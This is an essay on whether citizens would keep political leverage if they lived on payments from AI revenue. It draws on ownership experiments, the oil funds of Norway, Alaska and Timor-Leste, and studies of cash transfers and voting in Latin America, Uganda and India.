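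In laboratory games in Uganda, players were more willing to punish a leader who kept too much of a shared fund when prompts told them part of the fund was theirs. A national survey experiment there made people feel more ownership but had no significant effect on the full sample's behavior, according to Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) in *Public Resources and Accountability*.

Alvarado and colleagues ran their own test in Peru, where municipalities near mines receive part of the state's mining revenue. In February 2024, interviewers spoke to 1,950 people in four mining districts that received similar amounts from mining and from local taxes. They told some people that their municipality had a budget of a certain size from mining, and told others that the same amount came from taxes. Half of each group also heard a reason to think of the money as theirs. In the mining group, they heard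 that the money was meant to compensate "local people like you" for the resources that others extract. In the tax group, they heard that it came from "villagers like you". One further group heard the size of the budget without a specific source, and another heard nothing.

The source made a small difference. Among people given neither reason, those who heard about taxes scored 0.13 points higher on a four-point scale of ownership than those who heard about mining. Adding the reason had no significant effect for mining money. For tax money, it raised ownership by about 0.15 points compared with hearing nothing, which was borderline significant, and the increase appeared only among people who knew they paid at least two kinds of tax. Many did not know this, and 42% of the group that heard nothing said they had paid no tax in the past year.

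The slight increase in ownership over tax money did not lead people to demand more of their municipality overall. They were no more likely to sign a petition for a public meeting about the budget, or to give up a tenth of their interview payment to send the mayor a postcard. The experiment was too small to reliably detect even the change in ownership it produced, so it could have missed a small effect.

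The one positive result was among people in this group who said they felt ownership of the budget. Their interest in monitoring the municipality was 0.17 standard deviations higher than in the group that heard nothing. Alvarado and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the difference was no longer significant when they compared these people with the group that knew only the budget's size. They also selected people by an answer given after hearing the text. Even in the group that heard nothing, people who felt the budget was theirs tended to be more interested in monitoring it, so the text may not have caused the difference.

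### What this implies for AI payments

If a sense of ownership drives scrutiny, a government might be able to keep its citizens watchful by calling an AI payment their share of common property. The closest test of this is the mining text in Peru, which did not make people feel that the money was more theirs, but a single sentence from an interviewer is a weak test. Alvarado and colleagues describe a longer exercise in the Ugandan survey. It told people how much oil money the country had received and how much each of them would get from an equal split, then asked them to plan how to spend their share. This increased the sense of ownership over oil money, but only among heads of households. A dividend paid every year into a person's own account might have a stronger effect.

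None of these experiments can show whether it would, because none followed people who received real payments for years. They were also about public budgets, and people might watch their own payment closely while ignoring the rest of the budget. Alaskans, for instance, have defended their annual oil dividend, but that alone does not show that they closely watch what else the state does with its oil money.

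Governments can also discourage a sense of ownership. De la Cuesta and colleagues note that Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's oil "my oil". A government or company that paid people out of AI rents could similarly present the money as a gift.

The way these experiments measured political action is another reason for caution. Saying that one is interested in a budget takes almost no effort, and returning an anonymous postcard takes only a short walk or a small sum. People who live on a payment would risk losing it if they criticised whoever could stop it, and no participant faced that risk. The town hall meetings in Kananga come closest to real politics, since people had to travel to them and face officials in person, but those officials were asking residents for money and did not control their incomes.

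Paler's results are more encouraging. If people who pay no tax object to waste as strongly as taxpayers once they learn of it, a government could preserve much of the scrutiny that taxes now encourage by publishing how it spends its AI revenue. But citizens could scrutinize spending and still lack bargaining power. If Weigel is right, people in Kananga spoke up partly because they could still refuse to pay tax, and recipients of an AI payment would have nothing similar to refuse.

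One possible remedy is to give people the money and then tax some of it back. The economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed this for windfalls in 2003, according to Alvarado and colleagues. Taxing the money might make people feel that it was theirs, although Sjursen's test of taxing a gift was inconclusive. But it would give them little bargaining power, because a government that pays people's income can deduct the tax before paying them.

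## Norway, Alaska and Timor-Leste: rules that limit politicians' control of oil money

Citizens with little bargaining power may still be secure if rules stop politicians from spending the money or changing the payments as they please. The usual method is to put the money in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and adopt a payout rule, a formula that sets how much the fund may spend or distribute each year.

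Norway, Alaska and Timor-Leste all have rules that limit politicians' control of oil money, but the stronger laws have not been followed more closely. Norway has mostly kept to a payout rule that has no legal force. Timor-Leste wrote its rule into law but has repeatedly withdrawn more than the rule recommends. Alaska's constitution protects its fund better than either country's laws do, yet since 2016 the state has paid residents much less than its statutory formula provides.

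### Norway

Norway's oil money comes from taxes on oil companies and from the state's own stakes in oil and gas. In its 2026 budget, the state expected to collect NOK 557 billion this way, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. After NOK 36 billion in petroleum costs, the remaining NOK 521 billion would go into the Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians call the Oil Fund. The state would take out NOK 452 billion to cover the gap between its other revenue and its spending. At the end of 2025 the fund held NOK 21,268 billion, or roughly €1.8 trillion.

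Norway's parliament sets the oil taxes and votes on the yearly transfer. The finance ministry decides the investment strategy, mainly by choosing a benchmark, a list of thousands of shares and bonds for the fund to follow. Parliament endorses the largest choices, such as holding 70% of the fund in shares. Norges Bank, the central bank, buys and sells the investments and votes as a shareholder without asking the ministry, but in practice it has limited room to depart from the benchmark. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), about 97% of the fund's value comes from the money the state paid in and the return on the benchmark.

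Norwegians receive oil money as public services rather than individual payments. The transfer from the oil fund goes into the general budget and covers about 27% of central government spending. An official who wanted to punish a critic could not cut off that person's share of the oil money, because nobody has an individual share. The official would have to target a particular benefit, such as a disability pension. The welfare agency pays such benefits under ordinary law, and claimants can defend them before an independent tribunal.

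Norwegians could also withhold more tax revenue from their government than citizens of a typical oil state could. The ministry expected taxes from the mainland economy, which excludes oil and gas production, to raise NOK 1,560 billion in 2026, more than three times the transfer from the fund.

### Why Norway's guideline has mostly held

In 2001 Norway's parliament endorsed a guideline that the government should spend, over time, only the expected return on its oil fund after inflation. The finance ministry estimated this return at 4% a year, then lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget because it expected investments to earn less. On a fund of NOK 20,500 billion, the ministry's assumed value for 2026, the difference is NOK 205 billion a year. The change forced no sudden cuts because the government was already spending only about 3%.

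A majority in parliament could vote for a larger transfer in any year. The government used 3.6% of the fund in 2021, during the pandemic, but budgeted 2.6% for 2022, the pensions magazine IPE reported. The 2021 spending did not break the guideline, which applies over time and allows extra spending in a crisis. The ministry thinks the government should spend about 2.7% in normal years to leave room for crises. The government proposed that share for 2027, or NOK 608.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

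The guideline has broad support among the parties, and the ministry publishes the percentage with every budget, so the public would see if a government overspent. But the fund's growth has also made the guideline easy to follow and given politicians little reason to abandon it, because they can spend much more while keeping to it. The fund's value more than doubled between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026. From 2024 to 2026 the government's planned use of fund money rose by about a third after inflation, while the share of the fund it used rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%.

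Norway has not yet had to follow the 3% guideline through a long slump in share prices. If the fund lost 30% of its value, the spending planned for 2026 would be about 4% of what remained. The ministry's policy is to adjust spending over several years, which may be sensible but also gives politicians a reason to wait. The IMF (2025) concluded that the rule had served Norway well but that spending was rising and tended to amplify the economy's ups and downs.

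A payout rule does not stop a state from becoming more dependent on its fund. Fund money covered 21.5% of Norway's budget in 2024, and the ministry expected it to cover 26.8% in 2026. If the fund keeps growing faster than the rest of the economy, Norway could follow its payout guideline every year and still come to rely more on its investments than on its taxpayers.

### Norway's dispute over American technology companies

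A government that depends on a fund may be reluctant to act against the companies the fund owns. Until late 2025, Norway had an independent Council on Ethics that looked for companies involved in serious abuses and could recommend that Norges Bank exclude them from the fund. In the summer of 2025, the fund's stakes in companies linked to Israel's war in Gaza caused an outcry. The bank sold several of those stakes and excluded the American bulldozer maker Caterpillar. The US State Department expressed disapproval, according to IPE.

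Much larger companies might have followed. The council was investigating several technology firms, and a UN rapporteur had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in a report on the occupied Palestinian territories. The fund's six largest shareholdings were in big technology companies, and its holdings in the sector made up about 10% of its value. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg told parliament in October 2025 that a fund unable to own the world's largest companies "can hardly remain a global index fund", meaning one that holds shares across the whole market.

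On 4 November 2025, Norway's parliament voted by 85 to 17 to suspend its wealth fund's ethical guidelines (European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*). The suspension let the fund keep its stakes in Microsoft and Amazon, and the minority Labour government needed conservative votes to pass it (Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025)). Under the interim rules, the fund's ethics council can tell Norges Bank which companies concern it but cannot recommend excluding them. The bank can still talk to companies, vote against their managers and sell shares within its ordinary mandate (the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025)).

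IPE reported that leading Norwegian academics welcomed the suspension because they thought large and arbitrary exclusions threatened a successful way of investing. *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objected that a company could now escape divestment if it was large enough.

In October 2026, a government commission proposed that the council only assess the risk of abuses and that Norges Bank choose the response. The bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it, according to the Norwegian School of Economics article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Most of the anger was about another proposal, which would let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons.

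*Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (Schjerva, 2026) discusses two further changes. Before excluding a company, the bank would have to consider whether the fund could stay broadly diversified without it, and whether the company's home country might retaliate. The commission did not say how large a company must be for diversification to become a consideration. Schjerva, a consultant, thinks the largest technology companies could become "too big to exclude", and that a credible threat from Washington might be enough to protect them.

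Norway's government will consult the public before it makes a proposal. It needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budgets, and both parties attacked the commission's report, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

Norges Bank would have reinvested the proceeds from selling the technology shares, so Norwegians would not have lost a tenth of the fund. They risked losing only the difference between what those shares and their replacements earned, and perhaps some American goodwill. That risk was enough for parliament to suspend guidelines whose aims it had endorsed unanimously. A public that lived mainly on the profits of AI companies would have far more to lose by punishing one.

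### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays its residents directly. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of the royalties it receives from oil companies, and of certain other mineral revenues, into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest this principal but not spend it. To change that, politicians would need the support of two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters.

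A state-owned corporation invests the fund and puts its earnings into a reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. The dividend comes from that reserve, which the constitution does not protect.

Alaska's legislators wrote a formula for the dividend into statute in the 1980s. The state takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, halves it, and divides the result equally among eligible residents, including children. If the fund earned $13 billion over five years, residents would share about $1.37 billion. The sum at stake in 2016 was nearly $1.4 billion (Bohrer, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*), or a little over $2,000 per person.

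Alaska residents apply to the state's revenue department for a dividend each year. The department can refuse anyone who did not live in the state for the whole of the previous year or who was sentenced for a felony during it. Applicants can appeal a refusal and then go to court. Officials therefore have little discretion over any one person's dividend, although politicians have a great deal of discretion over the dividends everyone receives.

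### The veto and *Wielechowski v. State*

For more than thirty years, Alaska paid the dividend its formula prescribed. Then oil prices collapsed between 2014 and 2016, leaving the state with a large deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money the legislature approved for the 2016 dividend, and the legislature did not override the veto (*Wielechowski v. Alaska*, 2017, Justia). Each recipient got $1,022. Walker called the veto by far the hardest decision of his governorship, but said that without it there might be no future dividends (Associated Press, 2017).

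State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state from dedicating revenue to a particular purpose in advance, so that each legislature can decide how to spend it. The amendment that created the fund sends its income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should reach residents automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto (Anchorage Daily News, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto*, 2017).

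The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It held that the 1976 amendment did not exempt the fund's income from the ban on dedicating revenue. According to the ruling, as quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, the legislature's use of that income was "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes".

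The statute still contains the formula, but residents cannot sue for the amount it produces. They are entitled only to an equal share of whatever the legislature and governor provide, which could be nothing. Courts in Germany and South Africa have protected some payments more strongly. The opinion piece *Court ruling on Permanent Fund dividend cut removes one distraction* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017) emphasised that the ruling left the decision with the people now responsible for taxes and spending, not their predecessors. That is a fair democratic argument, because voters cannot trade a payment for better schools if their representatives cannot change it.

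### Why Alaska cut a popular payment

In 2018 Alaska's legislature limited what it takes from the state's oil fund each year. The limit is now 5% of the fund's average value over five recent years, and the money pays for both public services and dividends. Legislators did not settle how to divide the money between the two, and they left the old dividend formula in law. Since then they have broadly kept to the limit but ignored the formula.

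| Year | Dividend under the formula | What the state paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2,100 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | about $2,400 | $1,100 |
| 2018 | about $2,900 | $1,600 |
| 2019 | about $3,000 | $1,606 |
| 2022 | about $4,200 | $2,622, plus $662 for energy costs |
| 2025 | about $3,800 | $1,000 |

A full dividend in 2025 would have taken about $2.5 billion of a $3.8 billion draw, leaving only $1.3 billion for services.

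Alaskans had shown fairly clearly that they wanted to keep the dividend. In an advisory vote in 1999, about 83% opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who promised to pay the full dividend and make up for the earlier cuts. But an Alaskan governor can reduce, not increase, the sums the legislature approves, and the legislature would not approve enough to keep his promise.

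Alaska had few easy options when oil revenue fell. It has had no state income tax since 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, so politicians could cut services, introduce a tax or shrink the dividend. Shrinking the dividend did not require a new tax law or make anyone hand over money they already had.

Cutting the dividend also suited people with high incomes. A loss of $1,000 is 5% of income for someone on $20,000 a year and 0.5% for someone on $200,000. An income tax would probably have taken more from the richer person. School districts and contractors also had strong reasons to lobby for the budget, while dividend recipients were spread across the population and many relied on the schools and roads it funded.

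### Timor-Leste

Timor-Leste, a Southeast Asian country of about 1.4 million people, restored its independence in 2002 and passed a Petroleum Fund Law in 2005. Petroleum revenue goes into the fund, which the central bank manages. Transfers to the government go through the state budget, which parliament approves. *The Resource Curse in Timor-Leste* (Scheiner, 2026) describes the system as rigorous and based on international best practice. Within five years, however, petroleum exports were paying for 85% of the state budget.

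The payout rule uses a figure called the estimated sustainable income, which IFSWF's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, a document from a forum of sovereign wealth funds, defines as follows:

Estimated sustainable income = 3% × (value of the fund + present value of expected petroleum revenue)

Present value means what future revenue is worth today. A country with $10 billion in its fund and expected revenue with a present value of $8 billion could take out 3% of $18 billion, or $540 million. Timor-Leste's oil and gas production has stopped, so the present value of its future revenue is close to zero unless new fields open. The IMF's *Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste* (2025) put the fund at 939% of non-oil GDP in 2024. Non-oil GDP was $1.947 billion, so the fund held about $18.3 billion, and 3% of that is about $550 million.

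Timor-Leste's 2025 budget was about $2.6 billion (Asia Pacific Solidarity Network, 2025), nearly five times the sustainable income. Based on IMF (2025) projections, domestic revenue and foreign grants would bring in only about $0.4 billion. If ministries spent the whole budget, most of the rest would have to come from the fund.

The law allows larger withdrawals if the government explains to parliament why they serve the country's long-term interest. Parliament then votes on them, so a government with a majority can usually get them approved. Withdrawals have averaged 5% of the fund a year since 2008, according to Stratsea's *Greater Sunrise Rescue or Fiscal Ruin*. Every extra $1 billion withdrawn lowers the sustainable income by $30 million in each later year.

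Forecasts of when Timor-Leste's oil fund will run out depend mostly on how fast the government spends it. If the fund earned 3% after inflation, withdrawals of $1.5 billion a year would empty it in about 15 years, and withdrawals of $2 billion in about 11. The World Bank expects it to run out by 2035, according to Macao News (2025), while the IMF expects this by the end of the 2030s if large withdrawals continue. In its *Budget Strategy Statement for FY 2026* (2025), the Government of Timor-Leste promises tighter spending and a value-added tax from 2027, but even under this plan the fund would last only until 2038. The government hopes that Greater Sunrise, an undeveloped gas field, will bring in new money before then.

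Timorese politicians may have overspent without being unusually reckless. Relative to the economy, their fund was almost twice the size of Norway's, which the IMF (2025) put at about 490% of mainland GDP in 2024. But it held only about $13,000 per person, compared with more than €300,000 in Norway. Timor-Leste's public spending averaged around 85% of GDP between 2013 and 2023, and the government collected less than 12% of GDP in domestic revenue. To stay within the sustainable income, the government would have had to cut spending drastically while the country was poor and still building roads and schools. It hoped the spending would create an economy it could tax, but that has not happened.

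Much of the money went to contractors who built roads, a national electricity grid and facilities for a planned petroleum industry on the south coast. The government also spent $650 million of the fund on a stake in Greater Sunrise in 2019. A large share of the cash payments to individuals has gone to veterans of the resistance to Indonesian occupation and their families. Officials must recognise someone as a veteran before that person can receive this pension, which gives them a kind of power over individuals that officials in Alaska lack. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the fund may cushion the national economy but does not protect households from rising living costs.

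Timorese citizens have still made politicians back down. In September 2025 students protested against a plan to buy new cars for all 65 members of parliament, and against lifetime pensions for former members. Parliament dropped the cars and abolished the pensions. This fits the experimental finding that people object to wasted windfalls as well as wasted taxes. But it is easier to organise protests against spending a few million dollars on cars than against withdrawals that pay for most public services.

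### What each place protected

| Place | The capital | The yearly draw | One person's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Parliament can spend it through the budget | A political guideline of 3% over time | None from the fund; ordinary law governs benefits |
| Alaska | The constitution forbids spending the principal | A limit of 5%, which an ordinary law can change | An equal dividend, whose size politicians set each year |
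| Timor-Leste | Parliament can spend it through the budget | A 3% rule that parliament may exceed | None from the fund; officials decide who qualifies for benefits |

A payout rule seems to last when a government has another way to balance its budget. Norway could rely on taxes and a growing fund. Alaska stayed within its limit by reducing the dividend. Timor-Leste had neither a large tax base nor a dividend to reduce, so it spent its fund's capital. Three cases cannot prove this, particularly when one of the three is so much richer than the others, but this explanation fits the pattern better than one based on the legal strength of each rule.

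Protecting a fund can therefore make the payments from it less secure. Once Alaska had limited the total draw, any money spent on dividends reduced what was left for services. A constitutional amendment could reserve part of the draw for residents. Half of the 2025 draw would have given each of them roughly $3,000. Dunleavy and some legislators have proposed such amendments, but none has won the necessary two-thirds majority. Even then, the dividend would shrink after several bad market years unless the state promised to make up the difference from taxes.

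The same cut would do much more harm to people who depended entirely on AI income. Alaskans who lost $1,000 or $2,000 could usually live on what they earned, but people without wages could not easily absorb the loss of half their income. They would also have a stronger reason to vote against whoever made the cut. Alaska's experience shows that a promise in a statute is weak protection, which matters for the 2026 proposals for AI funds that borrow from Alaska's model.

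Paying everyone the same amount gives Alaskans some protection from political punishment. A governor who cut the dividend to hurt an opponent would have to cut it for supporters too. Legislators could still change who qualifies, as they have done with people convicted of felonies. Shapira expected exclusions to begin with unpopular groups like this one.

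## Mexico and other democracies: do cash transfers win votes for the government?

A government that pays everyone the same amount cannot easily punish individual critics, but it may still gain votes from grateful recipients. If people reliably backed whoever paid them, a party that controlled the money from AI could stay in office without threatening anyone.

Most of the evidence comes from conditional cash transfers, which are regular payments to poor families who keep their children in school and attend medical checkups. These programmes often win some support for the government in power, but the effect varies widely between countries, and one of the best-known estimates relied on faulty data. In Brazil, where researchers have studied several elections, the electoral benefit went to whichever party held the presidency.

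### Mexico's Progresa

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had ruled Mexico for about 70 years when its government launched Progresa in 1997. An earlier anti-poverty fund had done more to win support for the PRI than to reduce poverty, and the designers of Progresa tried to prevent a repeat. The federal budget, which the Chamber of Deputies had to approve, set out the formula for allocating the money. A new agency bypassed the state governors and paid mothers directly. The payments averaged $35 a month, about a quarter of what a poor rural household otherwise lived on. A family could lose the money by missing school or medical appointments, but not by voting for the opposition, and families could read this in the programme's leaflets.

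Officials also wanted to measure whether Progresa worked, so they chose 320 villages at random to join in 1998 and made another 186 wait until January 2000. By the presidential election in July 2000, the early villages had been in the programme for 21 months and the late ones for six. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (De La O 2013) compared how the two groups voted. Turnout was about 5 percentage points higher in the early villages, and the PRI's vote was 3.7 points higher. The opposition parties lost no votes, so De La O concluded that the money had brought PRI supporters to the polls without converting anyone.

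De La O thought threats were an unlikely explanation. Families in both groups had a payment to lose, so threats could explain the difference only if parties had focused them on the early villages, which they had no obvious reason to do. Parties also sent no more observers to polling stations in one group than in the other.

The result did not hold when the data were checked. Mexico publishes votes by precinct, not by village, so De La O assigned villages to precincts, mainly by matching names. But the census and electoral offices had named places separately. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, located the villages on a map instead. The villages actually in one precinct had 97 inhabitants in total, but the name matching had added Ciudad Valles, a town of more than 100,000. De La O had calculated turnout by dividing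 votes by the adult population, so a mistake like this could badly distort it. Imai and colleagues found that the population was wrong in 71% of the precincts.

They then repeated the analysis with official turnout and votes as a share of registered voters. The ranges in brackets are 95% margins of error.

| Effect of joining early | De La O's measure | Official measure |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | +5.3 points (−0.6 to +11.3) | −0.7 points (−2.5 to +1.1) |
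| PRI vote | +3.7 points (+0.5 to +6.8) | +0.5 points (−1.3 to +2.3) |

When Imai and colleagues measured the PRI's share of votes cast, they found a gain of 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance. Using the corrected map did not change these conclusions.

The new estimates rule out a large rise in turnout, though the PRI could still have gained a point or two. Every village in the experiment was receiving money by election day, so the comparison shows only whether an extra 15 months of payments won votes. It cannot show how the villages would have voted with no payments at all.

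Imai and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Mexican public health insurance programme. In 2006, the governing party's vote share was 0.9 points lower in areas that got the programme early, give or take about 4 points. From the two experiments, they concluded that programmes run by fixed rules have no effect on support for incumbents. They argue that voters have no reason to thank politicians for a benefit that those politicians cannot grant or withhold, and that all the main parties voted for. The argument is sensible, but the insurance experiment cannot rule out a gain of 3 points, and insurance is less noticeable than cash that arrives every two months. A separate study of Progresa and its successors, Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich's *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, found no effect in the elections of 2000 and 2012 and a negative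 one in 2006.

Surveys had given a very different impression. In one set of exit polls, recipients were 17% more likely than similar people to have voted for the PRI in 2000, and 11% more likely to have voted for its successor in government in 2006. De La O warned that recipients may be more willing to tell an interviewer that they support the government than to vote for it. People who depend on a payment and fear losing it have a reason to say that they like the government, so what looks like gratitude in a survey could be caution.

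### Uruguay's temporary payment

Uruguay's left-wing Frente Amplio coalition took office in 2005, after a severe economic crisis, and introduced a temporary programme called PANES. It paid poor households about $70 a month, more than half their previously reported income. Most also got a card for buying food. Nearly a tenth of the country's households took part.

The government scored each applicant on factors such as education, housing and possessions, and paid only those who scored below a cutoff. Outside researchers devised the formula after interviewers had collected the answers, so neither families nor officials could adjust the answers to fit it. Households just below the cutoff were therefore very similar to those just above it, apart from the money. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011) compared the two groups in *Government transfers and political support* to isolate the effect of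 being paid.

About eighteen months into the programme, interviewers asked 1,942 households near the eligibility line whether the government was better than the previous one. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the current government. In early 2008, three months after PANES ended, the difference was still 8 to 12 points. By then, households on both sides of the line were equally likely to receive cash from a new programme, so the former recipients were not simply responding to a larger current payment.

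Zucco (2013), in *When Payouts Pay Off*, cautions against reading too much into those three months, because the former PANES households still had their food cards and the others did not. The Uruguayan study also has no data on votes, because the country held no national election during the programme and the ministry thought it would look improper to ask recipients how they intended to vote. Manacorda and colleagues found that confidence in the president was 9 points higher among recipients, and such confidence usually goes along with voting for the president's party. As in Mexico, though, some people may have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

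### Brazil's Bolsa Família

Bolsa Família, which combined several earlier programmes, reached 11 million Brazilian families by 2006, or about a fifth of the population. Town governments enrolled applicants, while a federal ministry decided who qualified and paid recipients through banks. Brazil did not introduce the payments at random, so Zucco compared similarly poor towns with different shares of families in the programme.

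In towns where an extra 10% of families received transfers, the governing party's presidential candidate did about 1.2 points better in 2002 and 1.8 points better in 2010. The 2010 figure is less certain because it falls to 0.8 when Zucco controls for each town's 2006 vote, though this adjustment probably removes part of the real effect. Surveys of individuals showed a similar pattern. Among the poorest voters in 2006, Zucco estimated that 79% of recipients would vote for President Lula, compared with 61% of similar people who received no transfers. In 2010, the figures for Lula's chosen successor, Dilma Rousseff, were 64% and 53%.

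The governing party was the centre-right PSDB in 2002, when its candidate lost, and Lula's Workers' Party from 2003. Both parties' presidential candidates did better where more families received transfers. Zucco found no effect on how many people identified with the governing party or on its results in elections to the legislature. *The Impacts of Conditional Cash Transfers in Four Presidential Elections (2002–2014)* (Zucco 2015) found a similar effect on the presidential vote at town level in 2014. The payments therefore gave an advantage to whichever party held the presidency, rather than tying poor Brazilians to the party that introduced them.

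Comparing similar towns cannot rule out every other difference between them, and a newer study casts some doubt on the effect. Phillips (2025) compared recipients of Bolsa Família with people on its waiting list, who had also applied and were poor enough to qualify. The recipients were more hostile to clientelism but voted no differently. As the programme grew, both recipients and non-recipients turned against their local incumbents. Phillips suggests that voters found it easier to resist a local boss once many of their neighbours could do the same.

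### Uganda's youth grants

In 2008 Uganda's government invited groups of young people to propose small businesses. It chose 265 of the 535 eligible groups at random for grants of nearly $400 per member. Four years later, the grants had raised employment by 17% and earnings by 38%. If voters rewarded governments for making them better off, this programme should have won votes.

*Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala 2018) found that recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party, and that they campaigned and voted for the opposition slightly more than members of the groups that had missed out. The published version gives three possible explanations: recipients did not credit the government with the grant, working in a group changed their politics, or higher earnings meant they no longer needed favours from the ruling party and were freer to oppose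 it. In an earlier version, Blattman and colleagues put most weight on the third explanation, noting that people with higher incomes supported the opposition more.

If financial independence is the right explanation, the form of the payment matters as much as its size. The Ugandans received their money once, and the government could not stop the earnings they made from it. A monthly income from the state might free people from a local patron or a bad employer, but they would then rely on the state. Grants of capital would therefore do more for political independence than an allowance of the same value, if the capital kept earning. In an economy where AI did most of the work, few people could turn $400 into a business, but many might be able to live on income from shares.

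### The average effect

*Do anti-poverty policies sway voters?* (Araújo 2021) combined results from studies of conditional cash transfers and found that they generally raised the incumbent's share of the vote. This probably describes the published research accurately, but the programmes differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The Progresa dispute also shows that even a randomised study can contribute a misleading estimate.

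Such studies can also miss voters who receive nothing. *Anti-incumbent Effects of Conditional Cash Transfer Programs* (2016) used surveys from nearly every Latin American country and confirmed that recipients were more likely to support the government, but found that the programmes might drive many of its other supporters to the opposition. A party could therefore win over most recipients and still lose votes overall.

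### Payments shortly before an election

Politicians often act as though voters remember recent payments best, and an experiment in Honduras suggests that voters do. Galiani, Hajj and colleagues (2016) found in *Electoral reciprocity in programmatic redistribution* that small transfers before the 2001 election had no effect on turnout or the incumbent's vote. Before the 2013 election, the size of the largest and latest payments varied between households, and the same researchers reported in a 2019 article that larger ones raised both turnout and the governing party's vote, regardless of how much the households had received in total.

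Without an experiment, it is hard to tell whether a pre-election payment won votes. Governments that expect to lose have the most reason to pay, which can make payments look useless, while payments by a government that was going to win anyway can look decisive.

Brazil's 2022 election is an example of the first problem. In July, with President Jair Bolsonaro behind in the polls, Congress raised the main monthly benefit from 400 to 600 reais until the end of the year. Bolsonaro lost the October runoff to Lula by 49.1% to 50.9%. The increase may still have won him votes, since he might have lost by more without it. Lula had promised to keep the benefit at 600 reais, so recipients could vote against the president without expecting a cut. Lula's party had also created Bolsa Família, which may have mattered more to recipients than who signed the latest increase.

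Several Indian states have introduced monthly payments to women since 2023, often within months of an election. Governments in Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Jharkhand did this and won. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs nationally, led or was allied with the first two governments, while the third opposed it, so the pattern does not depend on one party's popularity. But commentary on these wins tends to leave out cases like Andhra Pradesh, where a government that had paid large sums to women for five years won only 11 of 175 seats in 2024.

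The payment in Bihar in 2025 was unusually large and came unusually close to an election. On 26 September the state began giving women 10,000 rupees each (a little over $110) to start small businesses, ten days before the Election Commission announced the polling dates. More than ten million women had received it by the November election. The governing alliance, which included the BJP, won 202 of the 243 seats, up from 125 in 2020. Turnout was about 9 percentage points higher among women than among men.

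The money may well have helped, but other things had changed too. A party that had split the alliance's vote by running separately in 2020 had since rejoined it. The state had also raised pensions and made some electricity free that summer. Women had been voting at higher rates than men in Bihar's state elections since 2010, partly because many men work elsewhere. The opposition had promised women 2,500 rupees a month. A convincing test would compare women who received the money just before voting with similar women who were still waiting for it.

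### Gratitude, accountability and fear

Democratic theory expects voters to support a government that has made them better off. Zucco calls this ordinary retrospective voting, meaning that people judge a government by its record, and contrasts it with a captive clientele whose loyalty protects one party from competition. The evidence from Brazil is reassuring because it suggests retrospective voting rather than a captive clientele.

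Manacorda and colleagues offer a similar account of Uruguay. Voters cannot directly see how much a party cares about people like them, so a generous payment helps them predict what the party will do later. The paper shows that this could explain its results, including the support that remained after PANES ended, but it cannot rule out gratitude. The difference matters because a voter who is learning about parties should change her mind if a rival credibly promises the same payment, whereas a grateful voter might not.

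Recipients may also be voting to protect their income. If they would turn against any government that cut their payments, they have some bargaining power. But because they have so much to lose, they are also easy to frighten, even if no politician threatens them individually. Over one weekend in May 2013, nearly a million Brazilians went to bank branches and other payment points because of rumours that Bolsa Família was about to end.

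Fear of losing the payments does not seem to explain the votes Zucco measured. All four main candidates in 2006 wanted to expand the programme, and in 2010 fewer than one voter in ten thought any of the three leading candidates might shrink or end it. But this reassurance came from competition between parties. If only one party could credibly promise to continue a payment, recipients might have to vote for it however badly it governed in other ways. People without wages would find it especially hard to put other issues first.

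### If everyone were paid and every party agreed

A universal payment could make the incumbent's advantage much larger or remove it. If a fifth of voters receive a transfer and it makes them 11 percentage points more likely to support the government, the government gains about 2 points overall. If everyone receives it and responds the same way, the government gains 11 points, enough to decide most elections.

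There are good reasons to expect a universal payment to win a government fewer votes than a targeted one. A payment to everybody does not show that a party favours any particular group, and after some years people may regard it as theirs by right and stop thanking anyone for it. If every party promises to keep it, voters learn little about the parties from receiving it. Alaska's dividend has some of these features, and politicians there who cut it kept enough support to go on cutting it. But the main Brazilian parties agreed about Bolsa Família, and the incumbent still seems to have benefited. The studies cannot settle this because they compare people who were paid with people who were not, and under a universal payment everybody would be paid.

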